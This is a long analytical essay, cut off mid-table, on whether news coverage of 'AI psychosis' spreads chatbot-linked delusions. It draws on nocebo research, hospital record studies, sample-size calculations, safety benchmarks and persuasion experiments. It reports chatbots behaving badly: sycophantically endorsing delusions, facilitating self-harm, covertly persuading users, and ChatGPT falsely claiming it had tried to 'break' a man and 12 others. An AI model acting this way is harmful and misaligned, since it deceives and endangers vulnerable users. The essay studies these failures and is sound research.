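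About 70,000 New Zealanders take a thyroid hormone because their thyroid makes too little. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, the only brand the government funded, moved production from Canada to Germany. The tablets changed in size, colour and markings, but the active ingredient stayed the same, according to *Thyroxine* (2010). The doctoral thesis *Adverse Events Following a Medication Change* reports that tests found the tablets contained the correct dose and only the stated binding agents.

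The national monitoring centre received 14 reports of side effects between 1973 and the change. It then received 41 in eight months, or about five a month, according to Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator. In mid-June 2008, newspapers and television took up the patients' complaints. By the end of August, another 622 reports had arrived, or about 250 a month.

In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared reports from the month before and the month after each of three television stories.

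| Television story | Median reports per day, month before | Median reports per day, month after | Significant rise in total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 | Yes |
| Third | 12 | 15.5 | No |

After the first story, reports of the symptoms it named rose more than total reports. After the second story, only reports of the symptoms it named rose significantly. This suggests that the coverage influenced which symptoms patients reported as well as how many patients complained.

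The rise in reports doesn't prove that the coverage made anyone ill. Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, argue that patients normally report very few side effects and that the coverage prompted them to report problems they already had. That would be a detection effect. It would explain the rise in named symptoms as well as the nocebo effect does, since a viewer who already had a headache might connect it with the tablets only after hearing another patient do so.

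Some evidence suggests that the tablets caused a few of the problems. In the monitoring centre's report, *Eltroxin formulation change reports received by CARM*, Tatley (2008) noted that patients generally did not repeat stock phrases from the media. Some doctors had also sent in blood test results showing low thyroid function after the switch. Without similar records from before the switch, it is impossible to say whether the new tablets were the cause.

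In the second episode, the effect of the coverage is easier to separate from the effect of changing the medicine. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers reported complaints in February and April 2018, and television followed between September and November. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that the monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports a month before the coverage, 25.5 after the newspaper stories and 79 in the months around the television stories. The switch alone can't easily explain a surge in reports that came a year later.

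Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24, but this doesn't show how many people became suicidal because of the news. Patients on an antidepressant may already have such thoughts, and the broadcasts gave them a reason to blame the tablets. One broadcast also told viewers that more than 200 people had reported reactions, which could prompt more reports. Reports of dizziness, which no broadcast had mentioned, also rose, from 0.2 a month to 7.

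Hospital visits avoid part of this problem, because going to an emergency department takes more effort than filling in a form. In March 2021, German media reported that a COVID-19 vaccine might cause rare blood clots in the brain. *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis* describes a surge of patients with headaches at the university hospital in Essen after these reports. Some may have developed headaches because they were worried, while others may have had an ordinary headache and sensibly decided to have it checked.

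Together, these studies leave little doubt that health news changes what people report and when they seek help. It probably also causes some new symptoms, but voluntary reports can't show how many.

### The prevalence inflation hypothesis

Foulkes and Andrews proposed in 2023 that mental health awareness campaigns might increase the number of people who report mental health problems. Under their prevalence inflation hypothesis, some people recognise a real problem they had overlooked, which is a benefit, while others begin to see ordinary distress as a disorder, which can make them worse. For example, a student who decides that her nerves before a presentation are an anxiety disorder may start to avoid presentations, and avoidance tends to make anxiety stronger. The rising numbers then seem to justify more campaigns, which could raise the numbers further.

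This resembles Hacking's looping effect, but it can work without therapists or a newly invented diagnosis. Among chatbot users, it would affect those who worry about their own use. Suppose a woman often talks to a chatbot late at night and feels attached to it. After reading about "AI psychosis", she decides she is developing it. She checks her thoughts for signs of madness, sleeps badly and becomes more frightened. She is truly anxious and may well describe herself as a case, but she has no delusion.

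*An Experimental Study of Effects of Media Implication on Self-Report Symptoms* tested something close to the first steps of this process. Participants who watched a video about the health hazards of mobile phones reported more symptoms than a comparison group and scored higher on a depression questionnaire. The paper describes the effects as "really minor" because few people had more than mild symptoms. The video might have made participants feel worse, or only made them more willing to report symptoms. A single video also can't test the most important part of the hypothesis, that a label changes someone's behaviour over months until the symptoms grow.

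The hypothesis originally covered public awareness more broadly, so trials of mental health lessons in schools are not necessarily a better test of it. In *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions* (2026), its proponents reply that critics conflated the hypothesis with separate work on school programmes. A lesson that teaches pupils to manage their emotions could fail, or do harm, for reasons unrelated to labels.

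Awareness can also hide an improvement. In several rich countries, treatment has expanded greatly, but the measured rate of common mental disorders has not fallen. *Effect of community members' willingness to disclose a mental disorder* discusses the possibility that treatment did reduce illness but people became more willing to report symptoms, so the two changes roughly cancelled out in the surveys.

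### Which comparison fits delusions best

The table compares each case with chatbot-linked delusions. The last column covers whether publicity or exposure adds cases, a stricter test than whether it changes their form.

| Case | Does the person choose it? | Can expectation produce it? | Does the person identify with those portrayed? | Evidence that exposure adds cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-linked delusions | No | Unknown; it can probably produce fear and suspicion | Plausible, since many people use the same chatbots | No direct evidence |
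| Mass killings | Yes | No | Yes, in documented copycat attacks | Mixed for short-term rises; little sign that coverage drives them |
| Tic-like behaviours | No | Probably | Likely, since patients and performers were often of similar age | Moderate; stronger for the form of symptoms |
| School outbreak | No | Probably | Likely, since the girls went to the same school | Suggestive, but only eight cases and mostly personal contact |
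| Side effects after health news | No | Yes | Likely, when other patients describe their symptoms | Strong for reports; moderate for new symptoms |
| Self-labelling as ill | Partly | Possibly | Possible, if the label seems to fit | Weak so far |

Tic-like behaviours are the closest match to delusions. The patients didn't choose their symptoms, many were already anxious or depressed, and the symptoms took on details from other people's accounts. These cases show that media contagion doesn't require a decision to copy, which removes one objection to the claim that delusions could spread. But they fit almost as well with the rival view that media changes the form of people's illness without making more people ill. The clearest evidence is that the videos influenced the form of the symptoms, and some of those teenagers might otherwise have had seizures, pain or panic attacks.

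The comparison fails in two ways. A video shows the symptom itself, often repeatedly, while a news story only describes a delusion, usually as a mistaken belief. An arm can also start jerking in a moment, whereas a delusion lasts only if the person keeps believing it through weeks of contrary evidence from family, friends and everyday life.

The nocebo studies provide the best evidence that news affects symptoms, but their findings probably apply more to frightened readers than to deluded ones. Someone who expects a headache may get one, but expecting a chatbot to deceive him should make him less likely to believe it when it calls him a prophet. The exception is a person prone to persecutory ideas, who could read that chatbots are driving people mad and conclude that his own is doing it to him on purpose.

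Self-labelling is similarly limited because it requires people to think they are ill, and most people with a firm delusion do not. The hypothesis could explain why more worried users contact doctors or support groups, and why more people reinterpret a past episode once it is over, but it can't easily explain how someone comes to believe that ChatGPT is conscious and needs rescuing.

Mass killing is the behaviour least like chatbot-linked delusions, because it takes planning, weapons and a decision to act. The one useful parallel is that delusions, like copycat attacks, may appear too late to be detected in a study that covers only the weeks after a big story.

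## Whether case counts could reveal an effect of coverage

The most direct test would be to compare the number of new psychosis cases before and after the major news stories. Two hospital systems have searched their records for chatbot-linked cases, and many clinicians have described what they see in practice. But none of them set out to measure an effect of news coverage, and their numbers are small and depend heavily on who happened to mention a chatbot.

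### What clinicians have found

The finding that 61% of cases were first episodes comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The team searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They looked for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes by hand, which left 73 people. For 28 of them (0.013% of all patients searched), the notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse, which was the team's definition of AI psychosis. Another 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use.

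Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, but raters judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases. In 18, they judged that it had worsened existing symptoms. The team counted a first episode if staff recorded the chatbot use when the patient first sought care for psychotic symptoms, which often begin well before then. Since 24 of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment, at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients must have had one too.

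Bergson and colleagues compared the dates of the cases with a product launch, not with press coverage. Staff documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the search period, about 16 would have come after the release. But the time after the release includes about a year before the major stories and a year after them, so this comparison can't show whether coverage made a difference. It isn't a good test of sycophancy's effect either, because the update that OpenAI admitted was too sycophantic came 11 months after the launch.

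The patients with AI delusions but no documented chatbot use may be the most interesting group for studying the effect of coverage. Some could have learned about AI from the news, much as earlier patients developed delusions about the internet without having used it. Others may have used chatbots without anyone recording it.

Østergaard's group in Denmark had already done a similar search. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, it covered nearly 54,000 patients treated by the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings generated by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, using a broader definition of harm than Vanderbilt's. The 38 included 11 patients with worsened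 delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five with eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

Notes about possible harm became more common over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that part of the increase was probably due to greater awareness among staff. The search ended just as press coverage was starting to grow rapidly, so the coverage that followed can't explain the increase. The Danish data suggest that recorded cases were already rising before the label "AI psychosis" became widely known. The published data cover almost no time after the big stories, so repeating the search for later months would give a useful comparison.

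John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he began reading about AI psychosis in the news, but he says in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that it never came. He believes that chatbots very rarely trigger psychosis in people with no history of it, and that patients are not coming to hospital saying that AI caused their illness. But people who believe their chatbot is divine would be unlikely to say that it made them ill. Torous gives no count, case definition or comparison of dates, so he is reporting an impression. It is still some evidence against a very large effect, because emergency departments would probably have noticed one.

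A small effect would be easy to miss. Suppose a clinic sees 200 people with first episodes a year, and two of the cases are chatbot-linked. If coverage doubled that number to four, the clinic's psychiatrists could sincerely report that they had seen no change.

Other clinicians give accounts closer to those in the press. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that many are seeing a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences, most of them negative, to The New York Times, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* in Becker's Behavioral Health. One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the number the record search found at the whole centre in more than three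 years, so either this psychologist sees unusual patients or many cases are missing from the records. The replies can't show how common such cases are, because clinicians who had seen none had less reason to answer.

### Why a rising count can't settle the matter

Suppose a hospital finds twice as many chatbot-linked cases in the year after mid-2025 as in the year before. Coverage could have caused the increase, but several other things changed at about the same time.

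More people were using chatbots, which would raise the case count even if chatbots harmed nobody. University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice. Those are also the peak years for the onset of psychosis, so some of these users will fall ill in any year. If the share of young people using chatbots this way doubled, the number of new patients who had recently done so would roughly double too. Case counts would then rise gradually with chatbot use, and neutral mentions of chatbots would rise alongside harmful ones. Researchers can't correct for this by dividing by the number of users, because *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that there are hardly any estimates of how many patients use chatbots this way.

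The chatbots changed as well. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Cases among a product's users should rise suddenly when its model gets worse and fall when it improves. These would be real changes in illness, so they would also affect the total number of psychotic episodes. Such changes are hard to separate from contagion because the sycophantic update to GPT-4o came only weeks before the first major stories.

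Clinicians also began to ask patients about chatbots. If 100 patients a year have a chatbot-linked delusion and staff ask one in ten about chatbots, about ten cases will enter the records. If staff ask four in ten, about 40 will, even though no more people have become ill. The increase should be abrupt when a clinic adds the question to its standard assessment, and the records should also show more harmless chatbot use. Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists to take a "technological history" from patients, and more clinics may now be doing so. The Vanderbilt search began after clinicians noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

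Once the label "AI psychosis" had spread, patients and relatives could offer it without being asked, and it would start to appear in clinical notes. Clinics would then record more chatbot-linked cases even if they hadn't changed their questions, while the total number of people with psychosis stayed the same.

Support groups and lawyers were also collecting cases by then. Their files would grow quickly after a web form opened or a lawsuit made the news, and many of the new entries would describe episodes that began months earlier. Sorting cases by when the illness began, instead of when someone reported it, would reveal much of this. Public databases also complicate the count because they may log research as well as events. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, lists the Danish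 study itself as an incident. It also states that chatbot use has "directly led" to worsening illness, although the Danish researchers stressed that they had not shown a causal link.

Coverage probably encouraged clinicians to ask about chatbot use, patients to use the label and lawyers to look for clients. So even proof that news stories increased recorded cases would not show that the stories made anyone ill. The New Zealand reports of side effects have the same limitation.

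### How many cases a test would need

Counting all first episodes of psychosis, whether or not a chatbot was involved, would avoid most of these detection effects. But a modest rise in chatbot-linked cases could be impossible to distinguish from random variation in the much larger total.

If a health service expects N new cases in a year, the actual number will typically differ from N by about √N through chance alone. With 100 expected cases, 90 or 110 would be unremarkable. When researchers compare two equal periods, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the counts has a typical random error of about √(2/N). They usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For that, the logarithm of the true ratio must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the random error. Rearranging gives:

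Cases needed in each period = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln RR)²

RR is the risk ratio. The table converts the result into population sizes using a rate of 25 first episodes per 100,000 people a year. This is a round number in line with published estimates, which vary a good deal between places. If the true rate were twice as high, the populations would be half as large.

| Rise in first episodes | Cases needed in each period | Population needed, one-year periods | Population needed, three-month periods |
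|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1,050 | 4.2 million | 17 million |
| 5% | 6,600 | 26 million | 106 million |
| 1% | 158,000 | 632 million | 2.5 billion |

The last row may well be the relevant one. Nobody has measured what share of all first episodes is linked to chatbots, and it can't be calculated from Bergson and colleagues' 17 cases because they don't report how many first episodes Vanderbilt treated in total. Suppose the share is 1%. If coverage doubled the chatbot-linked cases, total first episodes would rise by only 1%. Detecting that increase between two one-year periods would require a population nearly twice that of the United States.

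The number of first episodes needed to detect an effect depends heavily on the share assumed to be linked to chatbots. If that share were 5% and coverage doubled the chatbot-linked cases, researchers would need 6,600 first episodes in each period. If it were 0.1%, they would need almost 16 million.

The Central Denmark Region has about 1.4 million residents, which implies about 350 first episodes a year. With so few, a comparison of two years could reliably detect only a rise of about 24% or more. If chatbot-linked cases started at 1% of the total, coverage would have to multiply them by about 25 to produce that rise. A flat total would therefore rule out an increase that large, but chatbot-linked cases could still have doubled without being detected.

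Even these numbers are optimistic, since they allow only for chance. The total also changes with drug use, migration, waiting lists and diagnostic habits, and collecting more cases reduces the error from chance but not from these other changes. A study with 158,000 cases in each period could detect a 1% rise, but it couldn't show whether the rise came from coverage or from a change in how doctors record diagnoses.

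Researchers could instead count only the chatbot-linked cases. By the same formula, detecting a doubling would take about 33 cases in each period, or about 13 million people under the 1% assumption. But detection effects distort this count most, because it would also double if clinicians asked about chatbots twice as often.

An effect on suicides is easier to test for than an effect on delusions because the expected rise is larger. In the hypothetical country with 1,000 suicides a month, a 13% rise after a celebrity's death is close to the smallest that a comparison of two months can detect. Detecting a 2.5% rise, like the one Phillips found after less publicised deaths, would require about 26,000 suicides in each period. Researchers can reach that number only by combining the weeks or months around many stories. They could do the same for delusions, but delusions develop slowly, so the period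 around each story would have to be longer and would soon overlap with others.

### Studies that could separate the views

Dated chat logs are probably the most promising evidence, because medical notes rarely show when a belief appeared. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a "disclosure gap" in which clinicians may know that a patient used a chatbot but not what the patient told it. Shah and Morrin (2026) published excerpts from one patient's chats in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records.

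To test whether coverage has an effect, researchers could mark the first clearly delusional message in each patient's chat log and see whether these messages become more common in the months after major stories. They should use the date a story was published, not the date a user read it, because illness can prompt someone to read the story. The people marking the messages should not know whether a log came before or after a story. The patients should come from a complete series of hospital admissions, since those who volunteer after reading an article have already seen some coverage.

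The content of a delusion can also help date it. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who became manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He believed he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. His delusion drew on news about trade, and the tariffs suggest that it took shape in April or later. The dates in his chat log could show whether it came before or after he saw any story about chatbots.

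Comparing regions or languages could help separate the effect of coverage from the effect of changes to the chatbots. OpenAI's updates reach many countries at about the same time, but a case can dominate the news in one language and hardly appear in another. If first episodes rose from 1,000 to 1,080 where coverage was heavy and from 1,000 to 1,050 where it was light, coverage might account for about 30 cases. This assumes that chatbot use grew at a similar rate in both places. Many people outside English-speaking countries also read English-language news, which complicates the comparison. It also needs twice as many cases in each count, because it uses four counts instead of two. Detecting a 13% difference would take about 2,100 cases in each region in each period.

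Researchers could also ask patients what coverage they had seen before they became ill. The answers would be much more informative if researchers also asked patients whose psychosis had nothing to do with chatbots and healthy people who use chatbots about as much. If coverage causes illness, the patients as a whole should have seen more of it before onset than the healthy users had. If coverage changes only the content of delusions, exposure should be higher only among patients with delusions about chatbots. Relying on memory is a serious weakness, because a patient who has since read dozens of articles may not know whether they saw any before becoming ill. Browser histories would be more reliable, where patients agree to share them.

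AI companies have by far the largest datasets. OpenAI's weekly estimates imply hundreds of thousands of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, so random variation would matter much less. The number of users who show such signs for the first time in, say, six months would be more useful than the weekly total because it is closer to incidence. The company would need to use the same detector throughout and have people check a sample. Otherwise, a healthy user who asks ChatGPT whether he has "AI psychosis" after reading an article could look like a new case. Because OpenAI has a stake in the result, outside researchers should have access to the data and publish their analysis plan before they see the results.

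The table shows the main result each view predicts. It treats the three views as alternatives, although coverage could have all three effects at once.

| Measurement | Coverage adds cases | Coverage changes form and name | Coverage prevents more than it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First delusional messages in chat logs after major stories | More | About the same number, with more about chatbots | Fewer |
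| Total first episodes where coverage was heavy, compared with elsewhere | Higher | No difference | Lower, if the benefit comes through readers |
| Exposure to coverage before onset | Higher in patients than in healthy users | Higher only in patients with chatbot delusions | Lower in patients than in healthy users |
| Users whom a company flags for the first time | More after major stories | No lasting change | Fewer, especially after safety changes |

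The regional comparison would miss one of the largest possible benefits of coverage. If stories in American newspapers lead OpenAI to make ChatGPT safer, users in countries with little coverage benefit too, so the difference between regions would not reflect the improvement. A study could therefore find that coverage made some readers ill even though it had prevented more cases worldwide than it caused.

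## Whether chatbots' own accounts of these cases could do what news reports do

People can also learn about chatbot-linked delusions and deaths from a chatbot. A user may ask about a case in the news, or the chatbot may bring one up. Companies train new chatbots on internet text, including news stories, so coverage could also change how later chatbots treat users who have never read it.

### Asking a chatbot instead of reading an article

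A chatbot's account of a case comes from its training text or from a web search during the conversation, and the chatbot writes a new version for one user. The new version may leave out the crisis line at the end of the article, or the sentence explaining that nobody has tested the family's claims in court. It may also add a crisis line where the article had none. Three-quarters of the articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed had no crisis line.

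Editors can check an article before publication and correct it afterwards, but nobody checks a chatbot's answer before the user reads it, and two people who ask the same question may get different answers. If a newspaper leaves out how someone died, as reporting guidelines tell journalists to do, a reader can ask a chatbot several times in different words and may eventually get an answer. But a chatbot, unlike an article, can also respond to signs that the user is in danger.

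Many users will probably want to know whether the same thing is happening to them. The manic patient described by Shah and Morrin asked ChatGPT what mania is, probably after he had arrived at the hospital. ChatGPT replied that people with mania usually lose insight into their condition, and said his question was a sign that he still had insight. The general statement was roughly right, but ChatGPT was wrong about him, and doctors soon detained him for treatment. A leaflet on mania would have listed loss of insight as a symptom without telling him that he didn't have it.

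After he recovered, the patient gave the same prompt to a different language model, which told him to speak to a doctor. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second model received the prompt without the long conversation that had preceded it.

A chatbot can also alarm a healthy user. Someone worried about "AI psychosis" can ask every night whether she has the symptoms, and the answers may give her new symptoms to look for, much as health news can produce nocebo effects.

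In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots differ from social media and partisan news because they behave like companions. Chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and users who feel close to them may find it hard to stay sceptical. Dohnány and colleagues propose a feedback loop much like the amplification spiral of Augustin and colleagues.

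To illustrate the loop, the team had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 such conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No human took part, so the simulation shows how this model adapts to paranoid text but is weak evidence of how people would react.

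If the loop exists, it could change how a user understands a news story. An article about a man who thought his chatbot was conscious describes him as deluded, whatever the reader believes. Someone who believes his chatbot is conscious might ask it whether other people have discovered the same thing. A sycophantic chatbot could then describe the people in the news as fellow discoverers.

### What the safety tests measure

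Researchers do not appear to have published any test of whether chatbots' accounts of real suicides follow the rules for journalists. They have tested how chatbots respond to a user's own delusions and suicidal thoughts.

For an early test, reported in *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 scripts of 12 user messages each. Each script starts with ordinary loneliness or curiosity, moves on to a delusion and ends with a plan that could do harm. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half of the scripts and disguises them as harmless requests in the other half. The team ran the scripts on eight models in use in 2025 and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the replies.

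The models suggested professional or social help in 37% of the replies where it would have been appropriate, and never suggested it in 51 of the 128 conversations. Out of a possible six suggestions per conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.56, GPT-5 3.75, GPT-4o 1.75 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.69. The models did worse when the user disguised the delusion or the plan, which matters for news stories because asking about a stranger's death can be an indirect way of asking about one's own.

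*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of scripts: 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people in the team's earlier study of delusional conversations. Each model received the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then checked the reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be conscious or discouraging self-harm. The table gives the share of replies that showed each of three of these behaviours.

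| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm | Facilitated self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Replies in the original chats | 85.4% | 28.0% | 7.0% |

Comparing the models with the bottom row makes them look better than they are. The team deliberately chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved in these ways, so almost any new reply would score lower on endorsing delusions. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when the team ran it again. Comparing the models with one another is more informative, but even an ideal chatbot might not score 100% for discouraging self-harm, because the score covers every reply in an excerpt and some of the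 user's messages may not call for discouragement.

Longer conversations made some behaviours worse. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the standard excerpts, and in 41.1% when the team added the 350 preceding messages. A tester who asks about a suicide in the news in a new chat could therefore get a safer answer than someone who asks after weeks of conversation.

Neither benchmark tests how chatbots talk about other people's cases. The closest of the 16 behaviours in DelusionEval is telling users that other people admire them, which doesn't involve anyone else's illness. Companies have also released newer models since these tests.

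This gap would be fairly easy to fill. Researchers could ask chatbots about widely reported deaths, both in new chats and after long conversations with a distressed user. They could then check the answers for the features Chung and colleagues recorded in newspaper articles, such as whether an answer lists crisis resources or mentions an alternative explanation. The results would show whether a chatbot's version of a story is usually safer than the article it came from.

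### How far a conversation can change a belief

Experiments on political persuasion give a rough idea of how strongly a chatbot's account might affect a user. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

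Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. After the open conversation, the average participant was closer to the chatbot's side than about 64% of people who hadn't had it. The equivalent figure for covert argument is 51%, and it would be 50% if there were no effect.

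A chatbot's passing mention of a delusion case is more like covert persuasion, and probably has little effect on most people. A conversation in which someone keeps asking directly about the cases is closer to open persuasion. Velez and colleagues argue that experiments with open persuasion overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation. Their argument is less reassuring for delusions, because the people in the reported cases chose to talk to their chatbots for hours.

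Two other findings suggest why a conversation might influence people more than an article would. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with professional canvassers and champion debaters, among others, in 18,978 conversations. The chatbots were more persuasive, apparently because they could supply a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts were as persuasive as a chatbot limited to human speed and length. Unlike a newspaper article, a chatbot can keep adding details for as long as the user wants them.

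People also argue less with a chatbot than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assumed that an AI has a fixed position, so they saw no point in arguing with it.

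Conspiracy theories are closer to delusions than economic policy is. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. The standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. A version without OpenAI's safeguards had similar effects.

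In the experiment without safeguards, belief in the theories fell to 5.8 points below its starting level after one follow-up conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

Instructing a chatbot to be accurate would do little to prevent contagion. The newspaper reports that precede extra suicides are mostly true, and a chatbot could describe a real death accurately and still include harmful detail.

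### Why political opinions are an imperfect guide to delusions

The chatbots in these experiments were instructed to change people's minds, while the chatbots in the delusion cases mostly agreed with their users. Experiments on agreement have produced mixed results. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with chatbots made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but that chatbots' attempts to strengthen those views failed. If delusions worked the same way, an agreeable chatbot would do little harm, but they may not. People with settled political views have probably heard the arguments for their side many times, whereas a user with a strange new idea may never have heard anyone support it.

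The participants also differ from the people in the delusion cases. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence. They may therefore react more strongly than the average volunteer to an account that seems to fit their own experience. The corrections that worked in the conspiracy experiments might also fail for them, since delusions resist contrary evidence.

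A shift too small to matter in an election could still produce a noticeable rise in a rare illness. Suppose, purely for illustration, that proneness to delusions follows a bell curve, and that people more than three standard deviations above the average are delusional. That is 135 people in every 100,000. Moving everyone up by 0.034 standard deviations, the effect of the covert chatbot, would raise that to about 151, and moving everyone up by 0.36, the effect of the open conversation, would raise it to about 415. However, nobody has shown that delusions are the extreme of a trait everyone has to some degree, or that a conversation moves the most vulnerable people as far as it moves the average person.

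News stories can work as warnings, and some experiments on warnings support the view that coverage prevents harm. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before a conversation gave people some protection. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a simple label made little difference, but showing participants the chatbot's aim and exact instructions made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested. A detailed article about how sycophancy works is more like those disclosures than like a label. However, participants received these warnings just before chatting, while a reader may have seen the article months earlier.

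Laboratory results may also exaggerate what happens in everyday life. In a November forum post, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that chatbots persuade people very effectively in studies but finds no evidence of such persuasion outside them. Most people can close the window when a chatbot makes an unwelcome argument, but the heavy users in the delusion cases are the least likely to do so.

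### Chatbots that send users to the press

Chatbots have also helped create some of the coverage. In June 2025 The New York Times described a man who came to believe, while talking to ChatGPT, that he was living in a simulation. When he challenged it, ChatGPT told him it had been trying to break him and had done the same to 12 other people. It then advised him to alert OpenAI and the media, including the reporter who wrote the article. Journalists at the newspaper had received messages from people who said ChatGPT had told them to expose what they had discovered.

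ChatGPT has no access to strangers' conversations, so it presumably invented the 12 people. A chatbot can therefore spread stories of cases that never happened, including to users who are already delusional. If a newspaper had printed the same claim as fact, other people could have checked it and demanded a correction.

Journalists will hear more about users whose chatbots tell them to contact the press than about users who keep their beliefs to themselves. This is another reason not to judge how common such delusions are from the number of news stories. But advice to contact the press can also help, since a reporter may be the first outsider to question what the chatbot has told the user.

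ChatGPT also encouraged Shah and Morrin's patient to contact an academic who worked on AI and neuroscience. It suggested ways to brand and promote his revelations, although it advised him not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. When users publish such material, they put text online that presents the delusion as true, whereas a news story about the same person would present it as false. The difference could matter if later chatbots are trained on both.

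### How coverage becomes training text

Training a chatbot usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. If an article in the collection has a sentence that begins "The chatbot told him that", the model has to learn what chatbots in such stories tend to say to predict the rest. It learns about chatbots this way from many kinds of text, including science fiction, product reviews and research papers.

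The company then trains the model to answer questions as a helpful assistant, which is called post-training. Because the assistant is an AI chatbot, the model may draw on what it learned about AI chatbots during pretraining. If many of the texts show chatbots telling lonely people that they are prophets, the model may become slightly more likely to tell a lonely user the same thing. This could lead to more news stories and repeat the cycle, even if no reader imitates anyone.

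Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the general idea by pretraining four small language models that differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. The first model used ordinary web text, and the second used the same text with most of the material about AI removed. The third and fourth used the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, such as invented news articles and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. The third model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, for example by deceiving people or seeking power, while the fourth's showed them behaving well in similar situations.

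The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one good and one bad. The artificial documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations like those in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
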